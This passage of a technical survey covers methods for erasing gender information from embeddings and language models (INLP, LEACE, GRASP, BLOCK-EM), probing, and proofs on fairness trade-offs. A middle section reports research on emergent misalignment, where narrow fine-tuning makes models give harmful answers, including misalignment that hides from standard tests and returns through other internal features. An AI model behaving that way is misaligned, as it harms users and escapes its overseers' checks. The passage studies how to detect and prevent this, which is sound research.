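In the two-number example, "nurse" is equally far from "she" and "he" after the projection. A real embedding gives "nurse" hundreds of other numbers, which the projection barely changes, so the word stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information survives in these similarities between words.

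They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased embedding and GN-GloVe, which was trained to confine gender to one coordinate that users can discard. They excluded inherently gendered words such as "mother" and used the original embeddings to label the rest as male-biased or female-biased. In one experiment, they used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without using the labels. In another, they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

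| Embedding | Clusters match gender: before | After | Classifier accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Professions also kept their old neighbours. In the first embedding, the correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures the association well but does not determine it, so deleting the direction mostly hides the bias. A CV-screening program could still learn to score one group of stereotyped words higher than the other.

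Their tests use the most strongly gendered words, including "breastfeeding", "bra" and "burly". Some of these would cluster by subject even in a text with no stereotypes, so the 92.5% figure overstates how much unwanted signal remains in an ordinary word. The results for professions are better evidence of stereotyping.

### Repeated projection

If gender lies along many directions, a developer can keep deleting them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

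1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no linear classifier beats chance.

After 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing learned directions also erased more gender information than removing hand-picked ones. After ten rounds, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions based on pairs like "she" and "he".

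INLP did much better than the earlier methods on the clustering test, where the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.3%. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of non-linear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance, so testing with it alone would have wrongly suggested that the gender information was gone. The correlation between professions' original bias and the bias of their neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may count as male by this measure just because it is close to other scientific words.

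They also applied INLP to the Bias in Bios biographies and retrained the final layer, which predicts the occupation. The gap is again reported as a root mean square, in points.

| Representation | Accuracy: before | After | Gender gap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

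INLP cut the gap by about half for BERT, but it needed 300 classifiers to do so, and BERT's representation has only 768 numbers. Accuracy falls more when the attribute and the task are strongly correlated. On tweets labelled by sentiment and race, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% when both races were equally common in each sentiment class. When Black authors wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the race gap fell from 45 points to 15.

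### Why a classifier picks the wrong direction

INLP needs so many rounds partly because the direction that best predicts gender usually differs from the direction between the two groups' averages. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Women average 0.5 on the first number and men average −0.5, while both groups average zero on the second. The difference between the group averages is then d = (1, 0).

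A good linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), which is a different direction from d. The second number helps to predict the part of the first that has nothing to do with gender, so the classifier subtracts it. Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves a difference of (0.39, 0.49) between the averages, 62% as long as the original. A new classifier can use this remaining difference, and a second round of INLP would then reduce both numbers to zero. Projecting out d would have equalised the averages in one step and left the second number unchanged.

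*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection on word vectors, which removes the direction between the average vectors of male- and female-associated words. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and it changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

### LEACE and its theorem

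*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear erasure is complete exactly when every group has the same average representation. Erasure is complete when no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, which ignores the representation and always gives the base rates, such as 50% for each gender. The result holds for any loss that is convex in the classifier's output, including cross-entropy.

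The proof in one direction uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, replacing every representation in a group with the group's average can only lower a linear classifier's expected loss or leave it unchanged. If the averages are identical, this replacement makes every person look the same, and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. In the other direction, start from the constant guess and ask whether giving the representation a small weight would help. For two groups with shares π and 1 − π and averages m₁ and m₀, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

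π(1 − π)(m₀ − m₁)

This gradient is zero only if the averages are equal. If they differ, a small step against the gradient gives a linear classifier with a lower loss than the constant guess.

Many edits equalise the averages, and LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance. For two groups, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

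where μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix and d is again the difference between the group averages. In the two-number example, LEACE replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. Both groups then have the same average. The mean squared change is 0.36, compared with 1 for setting the first number to zero. In short, LEACE rebuilds the deleted number from information that does not differ between the groups on average.

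*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction to steer a language model, a common technique, is a special case of LEACE. The two coincide when the numbers in the representation have an average of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with each other. (A later section covers variants that keep factual gender, such as *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025).)

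On BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of a linear probe for gender to chance. The gender gap in predicted occupations fell from 19.8 points to 8.4, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Although the theorem still held, refitting the occupation classifier to the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 15.8 points, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

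This can happen because LEACE equalises the average representations of all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within one occupation. The average representation of female nurses can still differ from that of male nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem and trained each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen occupation, which may be why their gap stayed at 9.5 points after retraining. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise imposes the constraint separately within each category of the task.

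### Why non-linear traces remain

Two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose that after erasure one number is either −1 or 1 for women, equally often, and always 0 for men. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but a classifier that checks whether the number is far from zero identifies everyone correctly. A small neural network can learn this check, and so can the later layers of a language model.

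Suppose biographies of women mention either hospitals or universities but not both, while those of men mention both or neither. Each subject alone can be equally common in both groups, but the combination reveals gender. No single direction contains this information, so projecting out one direction can't remove it cleanly. Real traces of gender are less tidy than this example but work in the same way.

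The theorem also does not guarantee that a linear rule's accuracy falls to chance. If three women are at −1, −1 and 2 and three men are at 1, 1 and −2, the averages are equal, yet the rule "positive means male" is right for four of the six. This rule does not improve cross-entropy because its two errors lie far on the wrong side. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings, since a linear score can still tend to place one group above the other when the averages are equal.

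Non-linear erasure is possible but harder. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can stop every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a non-linear edit that converts Llama-2-7B's final representations from one gender to the other. New probes trained after the edit recovered the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1% before it, while accuracy at reading the profession fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. After three simpler edits, probes recovered the original gender more accurately than before, at between 89% and 99%. The conversion probably left a detectable trace, because a probe can learn that a shift towards "male" means the text was about a woman.

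### What deletion does to a language model's pronouns

Deleting a direction takes little compute, even in a large model. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) applied INLP to the final representations of Llama-3.1-8B, which took 23 to 26 rounds and about 20 seconds. The deletion changes what the model writes only if the model was using the deleted directions.

A small experiment in the blog post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* shows that a single gender direction may matter little. The author ran sentences about men and women through the language model GPT-2 and deleted one gender direction halfway through the model. One version used the direction found by a linear classifier, which amounts to a single round of INLP. The other used RLACE, which the makers of INLP developed later and which trains the projection against an adversarial linear classifier.

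After the single INLP round, a new classifier still recovered gender with 90% accuracy, down from 95%. After RLACE, accuracy was about 50%. The author also scored how strongly the model's choice between "he" and "she" followed the gender in the sentence, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum).

| Edit | INLP, one direction | RLACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Delete the direction | 0.82 | 0.73 |
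| Reverse the direction | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Double the direction | 0.90 | 0.83 |

RLACE removed all the gender information that a linear classifier could find at that point in the network, yet the model's pronouns still mostly agreed with the sentence. Later layers can also draw on earlier words, whose representations may encode gender differently. Reversing the RLACE direction flipped the pronouns, so the model was using that direction for gender. But doubling the direction slightly lowered the score when it should have raised it, which suggests that the edit also caused general damage.

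The author got similar results with a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, where deleting the RLACE direction harmed the model's writing on every subject. The score measures factual gender as well as stereotypes. In a sentence about a man, "he" is often the correct pronoun, but the edited GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she".

### Deleting directions during training

All of these edits act on an already trained model. *LEACE* suggested building erasure into training, but left open whether the network would then learn to encode the attribute in a non-linear form that the erasure would not remove.

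Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning in 2025. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, the developer identifies a direction v for the unwanted concept and projects it out of the network's internal representations during fine-tuning. The projection also applies to the gradient. If later layers send back a gradient g, the earlier layers receive g − (g·v)v, which doesn't push them to represent more of the concept along v.

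Suppose every nurse in a set of training biographies is a woman and every surgeon is a man. A model could label their occupations correctly from gender alone, but it would then mislabel male nurses. Deleting the gender direction should make the model more likely to learn from words about the work. But if gender is also encoded in dozens of other directions, as INLP suggests, the model may use those instead.

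Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that deletion also removes whatever the original model was using the direction for, such as working out which pronoun goes with "sister". Their alternative, GRASP, leaves the direction in place and stops fine-tuning from adding to it:

1. Fine-tune a small adapter in the ordinary way.
2. At each place where the adapter changes the network, find the strongest single pattern in the change, written uvᵀ, where v is the input direction it reads and u the output direction it writes.
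3. Discard the adapter and train a new one, subtracting from every gradient the part that lies along uvᵀ.

The method needs no labels because it assumes that the unwanted signal is the strongest consistent pattern in the change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, ignoring noise from limited data, the match between the pattern they find and the true signal is at least 1 − 2s/√r, where s is the strength of the task's average gradient relative to the unwanted signal's, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. With s = 0.1 and r = 25, the match is at least 0.96 out of 1.

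GRASP was tested mainly on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving harmful answers to general questions. The same code presented as educational does not have this effect, so the unwanted signal is the malicious intent that the examples imply, not the code itself. With a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of what the model had gained on the coding task. With a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the political drift caused by training on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit.

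Gender stereotypes are a harder target for GRASP. The proof assumes that the original model predicts the unwanted signal poorly, which is why the signal produces large gradients. But most language models would already predict a link between nurses and women. GRASP also preserves whatever the model had already learned along a direction, so it would leave an existing stereotype in place.

### A penalty on internal features

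Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, replaced deletion with an adjustable penalty. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of tens of thousands of features, many of them interpretable. To choose which features to penalise, they compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after it became misaligned and looked for those whose average activity had changed most. They kept a feature only if pushing it in the direction of that change made the original model misaligned and pushing it the other way repaired the misaligned one. This tests whether the feature has a causal role, whereas a gender classifier finds only a correlation.

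For features that promote misalignment, the loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × average of max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is the feature's activity in the model being trained and z_base its activity in a frozen copy of the original. A mirror-image term covers features that suppress misalignment. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature past its original level in the harmful direction.

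Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features using examples of bad financial advice and then trained models on six kinds of narrow, harmful data. At λ = 13,000, misaligned answers to general questions fell by 93% on average. Performance on the narrow task fell by 4% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

However, the misalignment came back after prolonged training. Their evidence suggests that the model began to produce the same behaviour through other features or layers. *LEACE* had warned about this kind of workaround, although the new route need not be non-linear. A penalty that works at one checkpoint may therefore fail later, as Liu and colleagues also found with gradient reversal.

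Misalignment can also persist in cases that ordinary tests do not cover. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied other remedies, including mixing in harmless data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. Both reduced or eliminated bad answers to the usual test questions, but the misalignment reappeared when the prompts resembled the training data. Even a model whose training data contained only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as Python strings. These remedies do not delete directions, but methods that do could be tested in the same way. For gender, that would mean checking an edited model on text like the biographies or CVs it was trained on, as well as on short benchmark sentences.

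## Inspections of models after debiasing

A developer can also reduce gender bias by fine-tuning a model on unbiased text, without choosing a direction to delete. The model's answers may then look fair while its representations still link nurses with women. Researchers check for this by measuring bias in both the fine-tuned model's answers (expressed bias) and its representations (encoded bias).

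### Measuring both kinds of bias with the same prompts

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) used the same short openings, such as "My friend is a nurse", to measure both expressed and encoded bias in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The openings covered 14 professions, 16 sports, and subjects with no obvious link to gender, such as months and diseases.

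To measure expressed bias, they had each model write 60 continuations per profession. A larger model then labelled the person in each one as female, male or neutral. The score for a profession is

bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

The polarisation of a group of professions is the average distance of their scores from the group's mean μ, divided by 1 + |μ|. If a model made 48 of 60 nurses women, 48 of 60 electricians men and the rest neutral, the scores would be 0.8 and −0.8. Their mean would be 0, so the polarisation of the pair would be 0.8.

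To measure encoded bias, they used word pairs to estimate a gender direction at each layer, then calculated how much the openings' components along it varied across professions. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with 200 random directions.

Fine-tuning each model on over 12,000 examples adapted from GenderAlign, WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ changed its scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following only a little. Llama's bias score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17, but the spread of the encoded values fell only slightly and stayed above the range for random directions. After fine-tuning, the encoded values still ranked the professions in much the same order as the original model's outputs had.

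Part of the improvement came from more gender-neutral text, which counts as unbiased in the score. A model that wrote 57 gender-neutral sentences about nurses and 3 about female nurses would score only 0.05, even though every gendered sentence fitted the stereotype.

Bouchouchi and colleagues then told the fine-tuned models to describe each person according to the gender roles of an earlier era. Llama's polarisation for professions returned to 0.39, close to the original 0.44. Because the models were instructed to use stereotypes, this result shows that Llama still encodes them, but not that it would use them unprompted. Deleting the gender direction at every layer reduced polarisation to 0.11 in the fine-tuned model and 0.08 in the original, so both models were using that direction. However, the deletion also affects factual gender, so some of the drop may reflect a reduced ability to express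 gender at all.

### Why the stories kept their stereotypes

The team also asked for two kinds of longer text about the same professions. In reading exercises for people learning English, fine-tuning cut Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. In bedtime stories, fine-tuning did not reduce the bias, even though these prompts contained no adversarial instruction.

Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that the training did not generalise to the more complex task. Their sample outputs suggest a more specific reason, which is that the model may mainly have learned to avoid gender, and this is harder in a story than in a reading exercise. Before fine-tuning, a reading exercise introduced a librarian called Emily. Afterwards, the exercise described what librarians do and referred to them as "they". The bedtime story about a nurse had a heroine called Luna before fine-tuning and one called Emma afterwards.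 An exercise can avoid gender by describing the job, but a story usually needs a character with a name and a pronoun. This explanation is a guess from a handful of examples, but it fits the increase in neutral text.

Earlier studies often found that encoded bias barely predicts expressed bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues found a strong link and suggest that the earlier studies missed it because they used different texts and definitions for the two measurements. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found that the link varies between models, with a correlation of 0.55 in the chat version of Llama-2-7B and weaker agreement in BERT.

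### Female inside, male in the answer

Encoded and expressed bias can even point in opposite directions. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied four models that answer questions about images. For each of 15 occupations, they generated 60 pictures of workers with their faces and other signs of gender hidden. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. They then required a one-word guess, "male" or "female".

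| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |

All four models guessed "male" more often for hairdressers than for pilots, so the answers do not simply follow occupational stereotypes.

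Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined what the models encoded by converting the representation of each image patch into the form the model uses for words. They looked up the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. For images of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the nearest words were mostly female in the middle layers, but this skew shrank or reversed before the output. Male associations persisted through all layers.

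One possible explanation is that training the models to be helpful and inoffensive taught them to suppress female associations. To test this, the team compared the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B with the instruction-tuned version, which was also trained on requests and good answers to them. The base version had the same pattern in a milder form, so pretraining created the asymmetry and instruction tuning strengthened it, at least in this model. This weakens the paper's broader conclusion that alignment hides the bias, because much of the hiding came from pretraining. The forced answers are also biased, but towards men in general rather than towards the stereotype.

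Deleting a gender direction at one middle layer strengthened the model's male default instead of making its answers neutral. On 20 pictures per occupation, the share of nurses labelled female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. The share of firefighters labelled female stayed at zero.

### Which training stage changes what

The study of OLMo 3 by Gadhia and colleagues, described in the first section, followed the model through its whole training. Each stage after pretraining raised the odds that a character of unstated gender would be a woman.

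| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

The intervals overlap so much that only the first increase is well established. The later ones could be noise.

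Multiplying the odds by the same factor in every job raises the share of women but leaves it unequal across jobs. If women were 20% of the people in one job under the base model, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise their share to 44%. In a job with 1% women, the share would rise only to 3%. The regression assumes the same multiplier for every job, so the evidence that the ranking of jobs persisted comes from the separate rates at each stage.

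The fine-tuning data do not explain the increase. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the workers mentioned in the study's 15 occupations were men.

When the prompt stated the character's gender, the base model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men. Post-training also reversed this difference, because each stage made the stories about men considerably more varied but added little variety to the stories about women. Counting characters by gender would not have revealed this. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) found that aligned models can amplify a base model's bias against transgender and nonbinary people, which a test limited to two genders would miss.

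*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) likewise found that instruction tuning reduced gender bias somewhat but left its pattern across occupations in place. For both Mistral and Falcon, the correlation between the base and tuned versions' bias across occupations was above 0.98.

### Whether debiasing survives later fine-tuning

If pretraining creates much of the bias, it would be convenient to debias a pretrained model once and let everyone build on it. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this approach in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), using RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They projected a gender subspace out of its representations at various strengths, then fine-tuned it to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies.

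The projection reduced bias in the pretrained model but hardly changed it in the finished classifier. At every projection strength, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. A model without pretraining developed much the same disparities, so training on the biographies alone was enough to produce them.

A regression supported this explanation. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this ratio.

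Balancing the biographies did not change the pattern of bias much either. Steed and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between the occupations' biases with and without balancing. The correlation does not measure the size of the gaps, though, and Han and colleagues did shrink the gap by balancing the same dataset.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. Its method fine-tunes a model on one task with a debiasing objective, then replaces the final layer and fine-tunes the model on another task without debiasing. Some of the benefit carried over to the second task. This may be because the method changes how the model processes whole sentences, whereas a projection removes only a fixed set of directions.

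Many developers now adapt a model by prompting it instead of changing its weights. Sivakumar and colleagues compared four models' bias in predicting the next word with their bias when answering multiple-choice questions based on WinoBias. The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 for every model, so prompting largely kept the order of the occupations. A similar result after fine-tuning would be more surprising, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The size of the bias did change in Llama-3-70B, where the average difference between sentences with "he" and "she" fell from 22 to 10 points when the team asked a direct question.

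### Whether a gain survives a change of evaluator

A debiased model may also improve only on the score its developer used. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, examined this problem in finished text, using 660 pairs of messages about climate change, with one message in each pair written for men and the other for women. One language model rewrote messages to make the pairs more alike, a second chose which rewrites to keep, and a third, which had no part in the choice, rated the remaining differences in tone from 0 to 3.

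When the rewriter always edited the message that scored lower on a word-based measure of persuasion, the average difference fell by 0.010 with Gemma as the evaluator, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 0.028 with Olmo. The two evaluators often disagreed about individual pairs, and Islam cautions that such small effects may not matter to a reader.

Optimising the persuasion measure directly gave a worse result. Rule-based edits cut the gap on that measure between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309, but both evaluators found the messages had become less alike in tone. The study edited text rather than training a model, but a penalty also optimises a chosen measure and so carries the same risk. A developer should therefore test a debiased model with at least one measure that was not used in its training.

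### When encoded gender is harmless

One can reasonably argue that encoded gender does not matter if the outputs are fair. A model has to encode gender to understand "my sister", and suppressing a sensitive attribute can make a model worse at noticing bias, as *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found for race. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) acknowledge that encoded bias is only a theoretical harm until someone shows its effect on a task.

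One of their experiments supports the reply. They left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer to predict occupations, using biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women was only 0.15. RoBERTa's representations could not have changed, so the final layer had learned to make little use of the gender information in them.

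Their main experiment shows how easily this protection can disappear. They fine-tuned the whole model on biographies debiased in different ways, then retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. They also measured how easily a probe could extract gender, with higher numbers meaning easier extraction.

| Training data | Ease of extracting gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after |
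|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Retraining one layer undid most of the benefit of discarding examples, which had looked like the best method by far. Across the models, the ease of extracting gender explained 5% of the variation in this correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. Encoded gender was therefore a better, though still imperfect, predictor of how a model would behave after retraining than of how it behaved before.

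The reply therefore holds best for a closed system, such as a classifier whose developer fixes every layer, tests it on the kind of text it will receive and shares only its predictions. It fails when other people reuse the representations. As Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out, image search, content ranking and hiring tools often use a model's representations but not its answers, so fair answers offer no protection there. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that these later users may recover a hidden attribute with a stronger model than the one used to hide it, much as Elazar and Goldberg did with new probes after adversarial training. Users may also add their own data, and *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) notes that a feature that is fair by itself can make a representation unfair when combined with others.

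Further fine-tuning can lead a model to give unacceptable answers about gender equality even when the new data contain nothing objectionable. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four chat models on about 1,000 examples from subjects such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. They then asked the models about gender equality among people. The share of unacceptable answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while scores on tests of general alignment hardly changed.

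The team designed the questions to resemble the training examples, so these rates show what can happen but don't measure how often it usually does. In a parallel experiment on privacy, mixing in general safety data did not reliably help, even with four times as many safety examples as training examples, but mixing in examples from the affected subject did help. A developer who fine-tunes a debiased model on ordinary business data should therefore test it again specifically for gender bias.

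Debiased models can still show bias when given unusual prompts, such as the instruction about old gender roles. Prompts that weren't hostile, such as a forced choice or a request for a bedtime story, also brought out bias. Refusals can also hide bias. *Silenced Biases* describes a test that exposes unfair preferences by altering a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often.

### What a probe cannot show

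A probe shows that a representation contains information about gender, but not that the model uses it. Orgad and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of RoBERTa with random weights. Gender was easier to extract from this copy (5.61) than from the model fine-tuned on the original biographies (4.12), probably because words such as "she" leave distinct traces even in an untrained network.

The interpretation of a probe's result also depends on the text. A biography usually states the person's gender, so a probe that recovers gender from its representation may be detecting only that fact. "My friend is a nurse" doesn't specify the friend's gender, so a representation that consistently leans female is better evidence of a stereotype. But even this lean might not affect what the model writes.

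To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) points out that debiasing a representation can improve later tasks only if the representation influences them, so this test also matters for choosing a remedy. The deletions by Bouchouchi and colleagues and by Marin-Llobet and colleagues both changed the models' outputs. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by adding a female direction, which changed some answers from "male" to "female". Adding a random vector of the same size did not, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

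If a deletion changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not use gender for the task or might use another copy of the information in a different layer or direction. The model still labelled 30% of nurses female after the deletion, and this partial effect is consistent with such copies.

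## Proofs about what removal must cost

Some of the methods described so far reduce accuracy almost not at all, while others reduce it a great deal. Unlike experiments, a few short proofs can show whether a better method would have avoided the loss, at least for yes-or-no predictions about two groups. In most of these proofs, the unavoidable loss depends on how much the groups' base rates differ.

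### Equal selection rates with unequal base rates

Suppose a program screens job applicants, and the employer's records show that 60% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. The selection rate is the share of a group that the program accepts. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if both groups have the same selection rate, then

error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ |60% − 40%| = 20 percentage points

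so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

If 60 of 100 men are qualified and the program accepts 50, it must turn away at least ten qualified men. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its selection rate. If two groups have base rates p_a and p_b and the same selection rate q, their error rates sum to at least |p_a − q| + |q − p_b|. By the triangle inequality, this is at least |p_a − p_b|.

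A program that knew every applicant's true status could reach this minimum with any q between 40% and 60%, and the choice of q would determine how the errors were divided between the groups. At 50%, each group has an error rate of 10%. At 60%, the error rate is 0% for men and 20% for women. If women were only a tenth of the applicants, a selection rate of 60% would give an overall error rate of 2%, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would hardly notice the loss.

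The proof uses only the predictions, so it applies equally to removal by adversaries, projections or text edits. It covers every classifier built on a representation that carries no information about gender, because such a classifier must have equal selection rates. By the same argument, partial removal lowers the minimum, for example from 20 points to 15 if the selection rates differ by 5 points.

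This is a minimum for the total error and doesn't estimate how much error equalising selection rates would add. A program that is already wrong about 15% of each group has error rates that sum to 30 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't rule out equalising its selection rates without adding any error.

The minimum error can also look misleadingly small when the outcome is rare. Suppose 10% of the women's biographies in a dataset and 1% of the men's describe nurses. If a classifier labels equal shares of women and men as nurses, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 9 percentage points. But if it labels 1% of each group as nurses, it misses at least nine of every ten female nurses.

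### Erasing an attribute without a task in mind

A developer may not know what a representation will be used for. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore measures the loss by how much the edited representation Z still reveals about the original representation X, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Erasure is perfect when Z reveals nothing about the attribute A, or I(Z;A) = 0, and in that case

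I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

where I is mutual information and H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A.

The proof counts in two ways what Z reveals about X and A together:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

The edit uses only X, so Z adds no information about A once X is known, and I(Z;A|X) = 0. Perfect erasure means that I(Z;A) = 0. Together, these give I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A), so the information Z retains about X can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains when A is known.

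If X determines A, then H(X|A) equals H(X) − H(A), and H(A) is one bit for an attribute with two equally common values. Perfect erasure then loses at least one bit. For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely representations, half from texts about women and half from texts about men. Identifying one of them takes ten bits. An edit could pair each of the 512 representations from texts about women with a different one from texts about men, and replace both with the same new representation. The result would reveal nothing about gender and keep nine of the ten bits. If X only partly determines gender, the minimum loss is less than one bit.

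This kind of one-to-one matching reaches the bound when the two groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. The paper also assumes a finite number of representations, none of which occurs in both groups. A partly random edit can reach the bound in other cases too, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that this was the only one. Suppose women have two possible representations with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while men have two with 0.5 each. If the groups are equally common, the bound is 0.94 bits. Converting the women's representations to a 50/50 split keeps only 0.70 bits, because one of the two new representations then mixes both of the women's old ones. An edit with three new representations, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in both groups, also removes all information about gender but keeps the full 0.94 bits, because within each group every new representation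 comes from only one old one.

In tests on synthetic data, the paper's editing method reached the bound when the lists matched. When erasing gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings, it leaked less than LEACE and INLP and kept about as much other information as earlier non-linear methods. LEACE can keep more than H(X|A) because it hides the attribute only from linear classifiers. Any method that exceeds the bound must leak at least the excess, so keeping 9.5 bits in the example means revealing at least half a bit about gender.

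The bound doesn't account for what the bits are used for, so losing even one in ten can still matter. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every surgeon is a man, the erased bit is the one that distinguishes nurses from surgeons. A classifier could then tell them apart no better than chance, whatever else the representation kept.

Erasing gender can also erase information about occupation, even when the two are unrelated. Any matching of women's representations with equally likely men's representations reaches the bound, including one that gives a female nurse the same representation as a male surgeon. Matching nurses with nurses would avoid this, but the developer would have to know that occupation will matter.

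### Equal selection rates and equal error rates together

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ between two groups, a representation that guarantees both equal selection rates and equal error rates for every classifier carries no information about the outcome. Guaranteeing equal selection rates requires independence, which means that the representation has the same distribution in both groups. Guaranteeing equal error rates requires separation, which means that it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome.

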